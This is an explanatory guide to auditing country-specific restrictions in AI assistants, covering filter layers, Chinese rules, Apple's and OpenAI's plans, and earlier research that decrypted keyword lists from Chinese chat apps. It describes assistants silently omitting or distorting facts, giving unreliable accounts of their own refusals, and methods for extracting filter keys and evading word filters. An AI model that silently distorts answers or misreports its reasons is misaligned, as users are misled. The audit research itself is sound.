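# How to audit country-specific restrictions on what AI assistants say

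## What a country-specific restriction is and where it can sit in an AI assistant

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Qwen are chat programs that run on large language models, which learn patterns from large amounts of text and use them to write answers. Companies offer the same assistant in many countries, which have different laws on what people may say or publish. For example, Thailand punishes insults to its king, and China forbids generative AI services from producing content that may harm national security. An answer that is ordinary in one country can therefore get a company into legal trouble in another.

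A country-specific restriction is a refusal, an omission or a change of substance in an assistant's answers that depends on a particular country. Companies build some restrictions on purpose. Others may be unintended, because a model can pick up a country's taboos from its training text. Auditors are outside researchers who test a product systematically, usually without access to its code. They try to find these restrictions and trace them to their source. This is difficult because an assistant consists of several pieces of software that run in sequence, and any of them can change the answer.

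### One question on its way through an assistant

Suppose one person in Shanghai and another in Sydney ask the same assistant, "What happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989?" In June of that year, the Chinese army killed protesters in Beijing, and the Chinese authorities have suppressed discussion of the killings ever since.

To treat the two people differently because of where they are, the product needs a country signal, which is any information it uses to determine which country's rules to apply. This could be the network address of the user's connection, the country of the account, the phone number, the place where the user bought the device or the language of the question. These signals may conflict. An Australian visiting Shanghai has a Chinese network address and an Australian phone number, and an outsider cannot see which one the product uses. Phone numbers matter especially for Chinese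 assistants. *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services* (Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues, 2026) describes how these services commonly require a code sent by text message and accept numbers from only a few countries, in some cases only from mainland China, where each number is tied to an identity card.

The broadest restriction a company can base on a country signal is to refuse service entirely. In *There is No War in Ba Sing Se*, Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026) sent questions from vantage points (network locations from which a tester sends a question) in 12 countries. They used the API, the programming interface through which developers query a model directly. From China, Cuba and Iran, the APIs for GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Haiku accepted the connection and then returned a notice that the company did not serve that country. Users there get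 the same notice whether they ask about Tiananmen or cake recipes, so an auditor should not count it as a refusal of the question.

A company can also replace the whole model in one market while keeping the product's name. Apple plans to run Alibaba's model Qwen inside Siri in China, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Apple confirms its AI features reach China in December, with Qwen*. Any answer may then differ between Shanghai and Sydney, even on subjects that no government cares about.

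If the company serves both users with the same model, an input filter may check the question before the model processes it. This filter is separate software from the model. It blocks questions quickly, and what the user then sees varies. When Ablove and colleagues examined five Chinese assistants in March 2025, Baidu's chat service displayed a pop-up that suggested changing the subject. DeepSeek, then running its V3 model, showed a stock refusal in place of an answer, with no warning, so a user could not have distinguished it from a refusal by the model itself.

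A restriction can also sit in the system prompt, a set of instructions that the company places before the user's message and the user normally never sees. With one added line, the company could instruct the model to treat certain events as out of scope for Chinese accounts. The model would then deflect questions about them in slightly different words each time, and its replies would look like ordinary conversation. The company could add or remove the line overnight without changing the model. OpenAI has promised never to use system messages in ChatGPT to intentionally compromise objectivity, but outsiders have few ways to check whether it keeps that promise.

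The model itself can pick up a restriction at two stages of training. Developers choose and filter the text it first learns from. If that text contains little about the killings, or mostly official accounts of them, the answer will be thin or one-sided even though nobody wrote a rule about it. Later the developer fine-tunes the model, training it further on examples of the answers it should give, and these can teach it to decline a subject or recite a government's position. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) describes Chinese law as affecting models through both training and filtering at the API. A restriction from training applies wherever the model is used, so the user in Sydney gets it too, unless the company makes a separate national version. Albergotti (2026) reported in *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* that OpenAI was working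 on one for the United Arab Emirates in February 2026, and that it makes such versions by training an existing model further because starting again would cost too much.

Many assistants search the web before they answer. A search filter checks the pages that come back and can drop some of them or stop the reply. If it drops pages, the user reads a fluent answer with sources and has no reason to suspect that other sources existed. A stopped reply is visible to the user, as in the March 2025 tests, where DeepSeek and Moonshot AI's assistant Kimi sometimes fetched search results and then halted before the first word of an answer. The search engine may also rank pages differently by country, which would change the answer without any decision by the assistant's developer.

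An output filter checks the answer as the model drafts it. Developers under strict laws need one because training is unreliable. A model writes partly by chance and can produce a forbidden sentence in reply to a harmless question. Assistants send text to the screen while they are still writing, so the filter often flags an answer after the user has begun to read it, and an error message replaces the text. Ablove and colleagues give an example from Qwen 2.5 Max. The server answered the question "Who is the leader of China?" by naming Xi Jinping, but the user ended up with a warning about inappropriate content.

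The last stage is display, which the app or web page handles on the user's own device. The device can receive the full answer without the app or page showing it. Baidu's service sometimes sent a complete reply, but the page displayed only the first word or two. Anyone without special tools would have assumed this was a fault.

### Four causes of different answers

Where a restriction sits and why it is there are separate questions. Country-related differences in an assistant's answers can have four causes, which people who compare screenshots tend to confuse.

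If the same request to the same product succeeds in one country and fails in another, the user's location is the cause. In January 2026, after a scandal over sexualised pictures of women and children, X said it would restrict its assistant Grok, DW reported. Grok would no longer generate images of real people in bikinis or underwear in places where such images are illegal, but users elsewhere could still generate them.

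A restriction comes from the developer's home law when a company builds its own government's rules into a product and sells it abroad. *Controlling information in the age of AI*, an investigation by the press-freedom group Reporters Without Borders, set accounts on three Chinese chatbots to New York and still received Beijing's official line. If the chatbots relied on that setting to determine location, the user's location cannot explain the answers. But the questions were in simplified Chinese and dealt with matters that are sensitive in China, so their language and subject could each have contributed.

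A restriction can depend on the country being discussed, so that the assistant is more guarded about one state than about another, whoever asks. In March 2026, the Oversight Board, the independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, used a network address in Australia to ask Gemini 3 Pro for a flyer for a protest against the King of Thailand (*Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?*, 2026). Gemini declined and cited Thailand's laws on lèse-majesté, the crime of insulting a monarch, although the request came from outside Thailand and went to servers mostly in the United States.

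When translating a question changes the answer, the language is the cause. A question in Zulu may get a more cautious reply than its German version. Lipphardt and colleagues offer two guesses about why, neither involving a government. Models are probably trained on little Zulu text, so they default to caution where they have not learned the local norms. The software that cuts words into pieces for the model may also split harmless Zulu words into fragments that resemble forbidden ones. Separately, a company may use language to guess a user's location and apply, say, Chinese rules to anyone who writes in simplified Chinese. That guess would be wrong for a Chinese speaker in Sydney.

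Local filtering in the strict sense depends on the user's location and ends where the law that prompted it ends. If a restriction depends instead on the developer's home law, the country being discussed or the language used, two people who type the same words into the same product get the same restricted answer wherever they live. A refusal of the Tiananmen question in Shanghai therefore shows filtering by location only if the assistant answers the same question elsewhere. If it also refuses in Sydney, the Sydney user has run into a restriction that no Australian law requires.

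### Hard refusal and soft restriction

A hard refusal is an open refusal to answer, or a blocked or deleted answer. A soft restriction is an answer that evades, omits or distorts the matter without any sign to the reader. Answering the Tiananmen question with "I can't discuss that" is a hard refusal. Three paragraphs on the size of the square and its place in state ceremonies would be a soft restriction, and so would an account of the protests that left out the deaths. Soft restrictions are harder to catch because users have to know the subject already to notice them.

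Researchers draw the line between hard and soft restrictions in different places. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) gives an API error as an example of a hard restriction and evasive language as an example of a soft one. Lipphardt and colleagues count any complete refusal as hard. Their soft category includes answers to a different question, facts buried in warnings, referrals to a helpline, false statements, and replies in which the assistant rejects a hateful remark about gay people and explains why. Under the definition used here, that last kind of reply is not a restriction, because the assistant addresses the remark openly and disagrees with it. The Oversight Board, by contrast, treats a flyer that is neutral about its target as a refusal, because the user had asked for criticism. Two audits could therefore report quite different refusal rates for identical answers,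 so readers need to check the definitions before comparing the rates.

Several ordinary behaviors can be mistaken for either kind of country-specific restriction. For example, assistants decline some requests everywhere for safety reasons, and a model that avoids anything to do with street protest will refuse to write a protest flyer about Chile as readily as one about China. Auditors can usually detect this by making the same request about another country.

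Missing knowledge is harder to tell apart from a restriction. A model trained on few pages about Cambodian politics will write a vague paragraph about the Cambodian government that looks just like a deliberate omission. The same happens with events more recent than the model's training text if web search is off. Asking about uncontroversial facts about the same country helps distinguish the two, since a model that is equally vague about Cambodia's rivers probably just lacks information about the country.

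Answers can also differ by chance. A model picks each next piece of text partly at random, so the same question asked twice under identical conditions can get a full answer and then a refusal. This repeat variation may be the only reason a person who asks once from Shanghai and once from Sydney gets different answers, which is why the Oversight Board put every request to every model five times. Dropped connections and overloaded servers can also confuse the results, since an interrupted answer resembles a blocked one.

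### What an audit must establish

An auditor first has to show that answers differ more between countries than between repeated tests in one country. For hard refusals, counting can be enough. For soft restrictions, somebody has to decide beforehand what a complete answer would contain, and that decision is easier to dispute than a count of error messages.

The auditor then has to find what triggers the difference, usually by changing one factor and keeping the others fixed. For example, the auditor might change the network address but not the language, or the country in the question but not the account. Asking the assistant for its reasons can't replace these tests. The Oversight Board warns that models' explanations of their own refusals are unreliable, and it quotes models that cited a general rule against criticising world leaders but wrote the criticism when asked about a different leader.

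Outside auditors will find it hardest to learn which layer produces the difference. The layer matters because a company can quickly switch off a filter for one country, whereas a habit from training stays with the model in every product that other firms build on it. Answers alone seldom show which layer is responsible, and the Oversight Board says that its test could not. The Board did remove one possible source of refusals by querying the models through an API and turning off the extra content filters of the cloud companies that hosted them. This method also means that the results do not describe what people see in the consumer apps. Auditors can learn more from an open-weight model, one whose parameters anybody can download and run on their own computers, because a refusal that persists there cannot come from the company's filters.

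Last, the auditor has to record whether the user is told about the restriction. If answers differ in substance between markets and users are not told, the difference is a silent value divergence, which can arise at any layer. The Oversight Board wants a notice that names the jurisdiction and the restriction. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, commits it to openness when local laws significantly change that behaviour. OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) goes further and promises to indicate in each response what type of information is missing and why. Censored Planet Lab, the Michigan group behind the study of Chinese assistants, collected stock messages that include "Sorry, that's beyond my current scope." A user who receives this message learns that the assistant will not answer, but not which country's rule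 is responsible, or whether there is a rule at all.

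## Laws, company rules and announced national versions

For some assistants, the rule behind a refusal is public. Governments publish laws and technical standards, and companies publish support pages, transparency reports and promises about how they will treat users in different countries. An auditor who reads these before testing an assistant can make a fair guess at which layer holds a restriction and which country signal triggers it.

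### China's filing duty and safety standard

China's main rules for AI assistants are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, issued them with several ministries on 13 July 2023, and they took effect on 15 August, according to a briefing by the law firm Latham & Watkins (2023). If a service can shape public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must carry out a security assessment and file the algorithm with the regulator.

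A guide from the Guangzhou city government describes two procedures. A company that wants to offer a large language model to the public applies for filing. The regulator's provincial office forwards the application to the national office, which publishes a filing number if the application succeeds. A company that builds its product on a model already filed, for example through an API, registers instead. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reports 748 filed services and 435 registered applications by the end of 2025, including 446 filings and 330 registrations from that year.

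According to the guide, companies must register services they offer to the public inside mainland China. On that wording, a Chinese company would not have to register a product it offered only abroad. The registration duty therefore does not explain why Chinese chatbots set to New York gave Reporters Without Borders Beijing's official line, but using one model for all markets could.

China's detailed requirements are in a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, issued on 25 April 2025 and effective from 1 November 2025. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published an English translation, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026). The organisations that drafted the standard include Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and MiniMax, as well as a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, so some of the companies whose assistants auditors test helped write the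 rules. "GB/T" means the standard is recommended rather than mandatory, but it is intended to support filing and registration, so a company that needs a filing number has good reason to follow it. CSET doubts that the authorities can enforce the stricter parts while Chinese developers compete so hard and release models so quickly.

The standard covers several of the layers where a restriction can apply, starting with the training text. Before collecting data from a source, the developer must check a random sample, and may not use the source if more than 5 percent of the sample contains "illegal and unhealthy" information. After collection, the developer checks another sample and then filters all the text, using keywords, classification models or human spot checks. Some of the material this removes is political. The advocacy group Human Rights in China (HRIC) cites a July 2026 report by the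 Resilience Innovation Lab and the Strategic China Policy Group, which found that China's AI standards treat departures from Party-approved narratives as a security risk. If developers apply the sampling rule strictly, a foreign news site with a lot of critical coverage of China could be excluded entirely, including its articles on other subjects.

During training, the developer must treat the safety of the model's answers as one of the main measures of their quality. One suggested method is to build a bank of test questions that can draw risky answers from the model, use it to adjust the model, keep adding questions and test again after each update. A company that works this way may change what its model avoids with every version, which is one reason audit results go out of date.

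The standard requires that at least 90 percent of a sample of a finished model's outputs contain none of 31 listed risks. The outputs are tested before any other software processes them, so a company cannot pass by adding a strict filter to an unrestricted model. It has to build restrictions into the model itself, and anyone who later downloads that model gets them too.

According to a summary by Tech Jack Solutions, a weaker source than the standard itself, assessors put 1,000 questions to the model to check that at least 90 percent of its answers are acceptable. The company also keeps at least 500 questions that the model should refuse. Assessors try 300 of them, and the model has to refuse at least 95 percent. A model could therefore pass after giving 100 unacceptable answers in the first test and answering 15 questions that it should have refused in the second. That leaves many failures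 for the input and output filters that Ablove and colleagues found in Chinese assistants to catch. The summary also says that a service must have a keyword library.

The standard also requires providers to refuse questions that are obviously extreme or that obviously invite illegal content, and to answer all others. Providers must also work to bring answers closer to common scientific knowledge and "mainstream perception". A company that follows both rules will answer a delicate question about Chinese politics but keep the answer close to the accepted view, so the standard encourages soft restrictions rather than hard refusals.

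Companies do not always follow that push. When HRIC asked Kimi K3, the model that Moonshot AI released in July 2026, to explain what happened in China on 4 June 1989, it avoided the question and suggested another topic. On a plain reading of the rule, a request to explain a historical event is not extreme. Assessors may read the rule more broadly, or Moonshot may refuse more than it has to, possibly because it fears the regulator. According to a July 2026 newsletter from the law firm Merits & Tree, the authorities took action against more than 14,000 AI products and removed over six million items of illegal information in the first stage of a campaign against misuse of AI. Enforcement on that scale gives a company a reason to refuse when in doubt, although the totals do not count political cases specifically.

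### Effects of other countries' laws

Outside China, the documented effects are narrower and come from different kinds of law. Siri AI, the rebuilt version of Apple's voice assistant, did not reach iPhones and iPads in the European Union with iOS 27, the 2026 version of the iPhone's operating system. On its *macOS 27* web page, Apple blames the delay on the Digital Markets Act, a competition law that regulates very large technology platforms. The Act is not a speech law, but an auditor who compared Siri's answers on iPhones in Berlin and Boston could still find large differences, because the two phones may run different generations of Siri. Mainland China also lacks Siri AI, as Hüber pointed out in *Qwen-Chatbot*, and there Apple cites regulatory requirements that it has yet to meet.

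Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, requires companies to report the orders they receive from governments. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* covers ChatGPT, its search function and several other services. During 2025, OpenAI received no binding orders under the Act from member states' authorities to act against illegal content or hand over information. Such orders therefore cannot explain any differences between ChatGPT's answers in Paris and Warsaw that year, but other causes remain possible because OpenAI also moderates content on its own initiative and in response to complaints.

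National laws on speech and images also affect assistants, sometimes outside the country that passed them. X promised to restrict Grok's images only where they are illegal, whereas Gemini cited Thai law to a user with an Australian address. An auditor may therefore trace a restriction to a statute and still not know where else the company applies it.

### Apple Intelligence in China

Apple announced Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features for phones and computers, in 2024. Bringing it to mainland China has taken more than two years, and press reports and Apple's web pages document much of the process.

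In February 2025, Bloomberg reported that Alibaba was building software to analyse and modify Apple's AI models on devices sold in China. According to MacRumors' *Apple Intelligence Plan for China Detailed in New Report*, the software would sit between the user and the model and filter content as the government directed, without the user knowing. It would run on the user's own device, where outsiders have some chance of inspecting it. Apple hoped to launch its AI features in China as early as May 2025. It missed that date, and in March 2026 it briefly switched the features on for some Chinese users before it had permission.

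On 15 July 2026, China's internet regulator published a list of seven approved AI services for smartphones, including Apple's, Samsung's and Huawei's. They were the first AI models made specifically for phones that the regulator had cleared, according to Caixin's *China Clears Mobile AI Models, Paving Way for Apple Intelligence* (2026). Alibaba confirmed that its Qwen model would be part of Apple's service, and Baidu said it was also working on features, according to Tolomia's *Apple Intelligence wins China approval, with Alibaba's AI model powering the rollout* (2026).

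English-language news reports called this step an approval or a registration. Merits & Tree used the Chinese term for filing, the procedure for offering a large language model to the public. A filing does not show whose model answers the user's questions. Samsung, for example, is on the same list, but the newsletter reports that several Samsung phones will carry a model from the Chinese developer ModelBest.

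More direct evidence of a filtering layer came from code in the fifth test version of iOS 27. TechNode reported that text in the code mentioned a "security mechanism" from an unnamed local company, which the phone would download and update automatically. The phone would process requests itself, without sending them to Apple or the local company. This fits Bloomberg's account of software on the device, although it does not identify Alibaba as the supplier. Because the mechanism would update automatically, the filter could change without an operating system update. An auditor may be able to extract the mechanism from a phone, as researchers have done with other encrypted filter files from Apple.

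In August, Apple published a Chinese-language support guide for Mac users, then withdrew it in less than a day. The guide described an option to connect Alibaba's Qwen to Siri for more detailed replies, including analysis of photos and documents, and to Writing Tools for creating text or images. Lovejoy, citing Reuters, reported in *Apple reveals how Siri AI features work in China* that users would have to sign in to their own Qwen account. That account may give Alibaba a country signal separate from any that Apple uses.

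Reuters then reported that Apple had trained its own language model for China with Alibaba's help. According to MacRumors' *Apple Trained Own AI Model for China Market With Help From Alibaba*, Apple is the first foreign company with Chinese approval to offer its own model. That contradicts Lovejoy's statement that Chinese law permits only Chinese models. The Next Web's *Apple trained its own AI model for China* says that Qwen answers questions and Baidu handles search. If all these reports are right, a restricted answer on a Chinese iPhone could come from Apple's model, Qwen, Baidu's search results or the local filter. Users can ask Siri to pass some requests to Qwen, so an auditor should at least record which model replied.

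Apple needed further permits before it could launch Apple Intelligence in China. *Apple Intelligence Coming to China in December With iOS 27.3* (2026), a MacRumors report based on Bloomberg and the *South China Morning Post*, described permits from the industry ministry to add two Alibaba models to iPhones. The Chinese government must also approve later updates to the AI models. The launch version would omit some image features and limit text-generation tools.

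Developers in mainland China could try Apple Intelligence from 4 November 2026, according to TechNode's *Apple Intelligence enters developer beta in China with Qwen integration* (2026). Qwen works inside Siri, Writing Tools and Visual Intelligence, which identifies objects and places through the camera. Ifeng's *iOS 27.3测试版上线* (2026) noted that support on Apple's other devices will follow once the company has the approvals it needs. On 1 December, Sina's *苹果iOS 27.3 Beta 3发布* (2026) reported that a third test version was out and that the public release was due later that month. In early December the service was still available only in test versions, so no audit could yet describe what ordinary Chinese users would see.

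According to its support page for iOS 27, Apple determines whether Apple Intelligence is available by where the device was bought, where the user is and the country of the user's Apple Account. Until Apple Intelligence launches in China, it does not work on any device bought in mainland China. On a device bought elsewhere, it stops working only if the user is in mainland China and also has a mainland account.

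A visitor from Sydney with an Australian phone and account can use Apple Intelligence in Shanghai, but a Shanghai resident can't use it in Sydney on a phone bought in Shanghai. An auditor who tested either phone in both cities would find no difference between the cities and might conclude that Apple applies no country rule. Location matters only for a phone bought outside mainland China that uses a mainland account.

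After the launch, owners of compatible phones bought in mainland China will be able to turn on a core set of features there. Apple's page does not specify which model and filter these phones will use outside mainland China. If the model and filter stay the same, a Chinese tourist's phone will still apply Chinese restrictions in Sydney.

### OpenAI's localisation promise and the Emirati version

OpenAI's statement of 6 February 2026 sets out what it will and will not change when it adapts its models for individual countries. It had already been exploring such adaptations with governments through its OpenAI for Countries programme. One pilot is a version of ChatGPT for students in Estonia that follows the local curriculum. OpenAI says that localisation may affect language or tone, but "cannot change the substance or balance of facts presented."

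OpenAI promises notices when the law requires it to omit information, but the notices will not include that information. It also promises to identify anything it adds, which matters because a government may want its own position inserted as well as its critics' positions removed.

These promises are hard to reconcile if read strictly, because an answer that leaves out a fact to comply with a local law no longer has the same balance of facts, even with a notice attached. The most sensible reading is that OpenAI will make legally required cuts but will not hide them. That would rule out undisclosed differences in values between national versions, but users in two countries may still learn different things.

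Some of OpenAI's rules, such as its bans on helping with persecution or mass surveillance, cover every use of its models, including national versions. But its commitments on factual balance and on making omissions visible appear in a list for products that OpenAI offers directly to consumers, so they may not cover a version that a government runs for its own staff.

On the same day, Albergotti reported that OpenAI was working on such a version of ChatGPT with G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company, for the government of the United Arab Emirates. It would be fluent in the local Arabic dialect and might have content restrictions. One person who had worked on the project said the UAE hoped the chatbot would project a political line consistent with the monarchy's. G42's chairman is the UAE president's brother and the country's national security adviser. An investment company backed by G42 owns shares in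 OpenAI, so OpenAI has financial reasons to accommodate G42.

A chatbot that followed a monarchy's political line would change the substance of answers as well as their tone. OpenAI would break the February promise if it offered this chatbot to the public as ChatGPT, but might not if it offered it as a separate product for officials. The report relies partly on anonymous sources, and the partners were still working out the details in February, so it is evidence of what the UAE wanted rather than of what OpenAI agreed to build.

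Ordinary users in the UAE would keep the global ChatGPT. OpenAI planned to adapt it where Emirati law prohibits content and to tell users when a restriction applied. Albergotti gives the hypothetical example of a country that bans promoting LGBTQ+ content, where a user who asks about gay rights might be told that the request violates local law. This matches OpenAI's public statement, and outsiders can check it with a consumer account, though the government version will be much harder to check.

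### From documents to predictions

Laws establish duties and company statements record promises, but neither is evidence of how an assistant answers, as Kimi K3's reply about June 1989 illustrates. Most of these documents do, however, imply something an auditor can test.

| Rule, report or promise | Expected result | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| China's standard: at least 90 percent of unfiltered outputs are free of the listed risks | A filed Chinese model still avoids or reshapes sensitive answers when an auditor downloads it and runs it without the company's filters | The restrictions disappear along with the filters |
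| China's standard: providers refuse only obviously extreme or baiting questions | Ordinary factual questions about Chinese politics get an answer, though perhaps a one-sided one | Stock refusals of such questions |
| Apple: availability before the Chinese launch depends on purchase, location and account together | Moving to another country changes nothing on a phone bought in mainland China | That phone gains Apple Intelligence on arrival in Sydney |
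| Bloomberg's report: Alibaba's filter is only on devices sold in China | Phones bought in mainland China contain filter files that phones from elsewhere lack | The same files are on phones from every market |
| OpenAI: localisation does not change the balance of facts, and ChatGPT announces legally required omissions | ChatGPT gives users in two countries the same facts, apart from repeat variation and omissions that it announces | A fact is regularly missing in one country, with no notice |
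| OpenAI: ChatGPT identifies added information | Any passage that localisation adds for one country has a label | A government's position regularly appears in one country's answers without a label |

Auditors should save a dated copy of each document with their results. Apple's guide to Qwen was online for less than a day, and the company will have to rewrite its availability rules when the Chinese service launches.

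## Keyword lists and filter tests in messaging, streaming and search services

Chinese internet companies kept lists of forbidden words long before they built AI assistants. They did not publish these lists, but from 2011 researchers at the University of New Mexico and Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto group that studies internet censorship, found ways to recover or reconstruct many of them. The researchers studied chat programs, karaoke-streaming apps and search engines.

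The method depends on where the filter runs. A client-side filter runs on the user's device, so its word list has to be there too, and a researcher can look for it. A server-side filter runs on the company's computers, so outsiders can only send chosen messages and infer the rules from the ones that do not get through. This is called sample testing.

### Extracting a word list from an app

*Chat program censorship and surveillance in China* (Crandall, Crete-Nishihata and colleagues, 2013) describes extracting keyword lists from two programs. TOM-Skype was the version of Skype for the Chinese market, and Sina UC was a chat program from the company behind the microblogging site Weibo. Both programs downloaded the lists from the internet and checked messages against them on the user's computer.

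The researchers first recorded each program's network traffic to find the web address it contacted for its list. The companies had encrypted the files at those addresses, so the researchers next had to recover the keys. This is possible in principle for any client-side filter, because a program that uses an encrypted list must be able to decrypt it.

Sina UC's encryption key was easy to find. The researchers searched the program for numbers that Blowfish, a standard encryption method, always uses, which led them to the function that prepares the key. They then paused the running program at that function and read the key.

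Older versions of TOM-Skype used a home-made cipher. The researchers redirected the program to their own server, which let them feed it any file they liked. They already knew that it blocked the word "fuck". By deleting half of the encrypted list at a time and checking whether the program still blocked the word, they found the line that contained it. They then made small changes to the encrypted text until they could infer the cipher:

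Pᵢ = (Cᵢ ⊕ 104) − Cᵢ₋₁ (mod 255)

Here Cᵢ is an encrypted byte, Cᵢ₋₁ is the one before it and Pᵢ is the decrypted byte. ⊕ is "exclusive or", which compares two numbers bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ. Newer versions had inherited Skype's defences against inspection, which the researchers bypassed by inserting their own code into the running program and pausing the part that decrypted the list.

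Once the team had the addresses and keys, they could download and decrypt the lists every day. They tracked TOM-Skype from April 2011 and Sina UC from August 2011, both until the end of January 2013, and collected 88 lists with 4,256 unique keywords. A fluent Chinese speaker translated each keyword and described its political background. The team then compared when the lists changed with the news.

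TOM-Skype added keywords within days of some events and months after others. On 18 March 2012, the son of a senior Communist Party official died when his Ferrari crashed near Beijing. Three days later, TOM-Skype added 24 keywords about the accident. On the same day it added nine about a train crash at Wenzhou that had killed 40 people eight months earlier. Zhang Dejiang, the vice premier in charge of transport at the time of the train crash, had just become party chief of Chongqing, which may have made the crash sensitive again. Nine more keywords that day concerned a Tibetan monk who had set himself on fire a week before, and the protests that followed. Since TOM-Skype added keywords on all three subjects on one date, some of the delay may reflect when its staff updated the lists.

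Extracting the keyword lists also showed that most versions of TOM-Skype sent the company's servers a copy of any message containing a listed word. Some lists were used only for this purpose, and they included words as common as "Internet". Sample testing would have missed this copying because messages containing those words still arrived normally.

A recovered keyword list is complete only for the filter that uses it. On 17 September 2012, Sina UC cut four of its five lists to one keyword each, which effectively ended its filtering of messages on the device. If the company moved the filtering to its servers, the researchers could not have seen it. The researchers had chosen these programs because the filtering ran on the device, although relatively few people used them. TOM-Skype had about 2.1 million daily users, while Tencent's chat program QQ had about 190 million.

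### Streaming apps

Knockel was among the researchers who first decrypted TOM-Skype's lists, and *Every Rose Has Its Thorn* (Knockel, Crete-Nishihata and colleagues, 2015) applied the method to the more popular apps YY, 9158, Sina Show and GuaGua. People use these apps to broadcast themselves, mostly singing karaoke, and viewers send them virtual gifts such as roses.

The researchers first had to find out where each app did its filtering. In one test, they sent a forbidden word, "falun", then a nearly identical harmless one, "galun", and compared the network traffic. If an app repeatedly sends both words in the same way, the filtering probably happens on the server. Three other apps showed this result, and the researchers left them for later work.

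The four remaining apps yielded 42 lists with 17,547 unique keywords, including 7,371 web addresses or parts of addresses. GuaGua had only 58 keywords, while YY's largest list had more than 13,000. YY used three lists. Words on one list, typical of financial scams, triggered a safety warning. Words on the "Normal" list turned into asterisks, and outgoing messages containing a word from the "High" list disappeared without notice. When an outgoing message contained a word from the Normal or High list, YY also reported the sender, recipient and full text to a server.

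Some entries had little to do with the government. In February 2015, YY added the web address of a competing streaming service. If a message had six or more English letters, 9158 replaced them all with asterisks, perhaps as a crude way to stop people from posting links. An auditor who found that 9158 blocked an English sentence about Tibet could easily have thought the topic triggered the filter.

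Citizen Lab's *Harmonized Histories?* (2016) reports on longer tracking of YY, 9158 and Sina Show. According to the Open Technology Fund, which had supported some of the researchers, the tracking ran from February 2015 to October 2016 and found 19,464 unique keywords. Companies often added keywords in response to the news, but YY also added them ahead of predictable dates. A later Citizen Lab study found that YY added keywords about memorials and activism in Hong Kong in the days before the 30th anniversary of the 1989 killings in Beijing.

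The lists also bear on a dispute about what Chinese censors want. King, Pan and Roberts compared deleted and surviving posts on 1,382 Chinese websites and concluded that censors mostly removed content that could prompt collective action, while often leaving criticism of leaders online. Knockel and colleagues disagreed because the streaming lists contained plenty of criticism, including insulting names for the Communist Party. Both findings could be correct, because King, Pan and Roberts studied the deletion of published posts, while Knockel and colleagues studied words that software blocks automatically, and a company can treat these differently. The lists do show that not all Chinese services generally tolerate criticism.

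### Measuring the overlap between lists

The obvious question was whether the government had given all these companies the same list. To compare lists, the researchers used Jaccard similarity, which is the number of keywords that appear on both lists divided by the number that appear on at least one:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Suppose app A blocks "June 4", "Falun Gong", "Ferrari" and "casino", and app B blocks "Falun Gong", "casino" and "Dalai Lama". Together they block five distinct keywords, two of which are on both lists, so their similarity is 2/5, or 0.4. Identical lists score 1, and lists with nothing in common score 0.

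TOM-Skype and Sina UC shared 138 of their 4,256 keywords, a similarity score of about 0.03. If both companies had used one official list, the score would have been close to 1. Among the streaming apps, the score was high only for lists from the same company. Researchers concluded that the authorities give companies general guidance on subjects to censor and leave them to choose the words. Crete-Nishihata told reporters that there was a lot of pressure to censor but little detail on how to do it, according to the Macau Daily Times.

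This is good evidence against a single word list but weaker evidence against central control. The measure counts exact strings of characters, and Chinese users evade filters by replacing characters with others that sound or look similar. Two companies could receive the same order to block a politician's name, list different misspellings of it and get a low score. The streaming apps' lists did cover similar subjects, such as sex, party officials and the banned spiritual movement Falun Gong.

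Sometimes one company added keywords on a subject while another removed them, which is harder to explain by spelling. In September 2012, during violent protests over islands claimed by both China and Japan, the Chinese government told websites in a leaked directive to remove material that could mobilise protesters. Crandall and colleagues found that TOM-Skype added 11 related keywords to a surveillance list a few days later, while Sina UC had just removed 10. However, Sina UC emptied most of its lists on the day it removed them, so the removals may have been unrelated to the islands.

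Jaccard similarity also understates copying when one list is much longer than the other. If 57 of GuaGua's 58 keywords were on a Sina Show list of 910, the score would be 57/911, or about 0.06, even though GuaGua had copied almost its entire list. Knockel and colleagues therefore also calculated what share of each list appeared on the other and took the larger figure, which in this example is 57/58, or 98 percent. This showed that GuaGua's list was an old Sina UC list with one keyword added. GuaGua's founders had previously worked for Sina and for the company that became Sina UC, so they most likely got the list from a former job rather than from a ministry.

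The same formula can measure change over time. Crandall and colleagues compared the first and last versions of each chat list, and nearly all scored 0.09 or less, partly because the companies had emptied several of them. A study of TOM-Skype's keywords from early 2011 would have been a poor guide to the program two years later.

### LINE's regional filter

LINE, a chat app from a Japanese company, had users in many countries but filtered messages only for those whose region was China. In *Asia Chats*, Hardy (2013) reverse-engineered the Android app to see how it identified those users.

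When people installed LINE, they chose a country and entered a phone number, and the app would not continue if the two did not match. It then stored the region on the phone. If the region was "CN", the app downloaded an encrypted word list and could check for a new version every three hours. If it could not get the list, it used a shorter one built into the app. The key to decrypt the list was in the app's code and was the same for everyone.

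A Chinese user who tried to send a listed word saw a notice that the message contained forbidden words. In incoming messages, the app replaced listed words with asterisks, but the preview notification on the recipient's screen still showed the original text. A sender in Canada saw only that the recipient had received and read the message. Users could easily evade the filter by putting spaces or full stops between the characters.

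Hardy could turn the filter on or off by changing the stored region. This is a very clean test of a country signal because the phone, the network and the message all stay the same. Hardy had also found the filter in the global app, which refuted the company's explanation that the Chinese version of LINE was distinct from the global one.

The South China Morning Post's *Chat app accused of censoring Chinese users* reported that the filter applied to any account with a Chinese phone number, even when its owner was outside the mainland. Location could still accidentally affect which word list a user had. Disruptions in China affected LINE from 2 July 2014, and *Asia Chats* (Dalek, Winter and colleagues, 2014) found that the company updated its word list the next day. The app could not fetch the update in China because the authorities had blocked LINE's web addresses. A Chinese user travelling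 in Japan could therefore have had a newer list of forbidden words than a user in Beijing.

### WeChat's two systems

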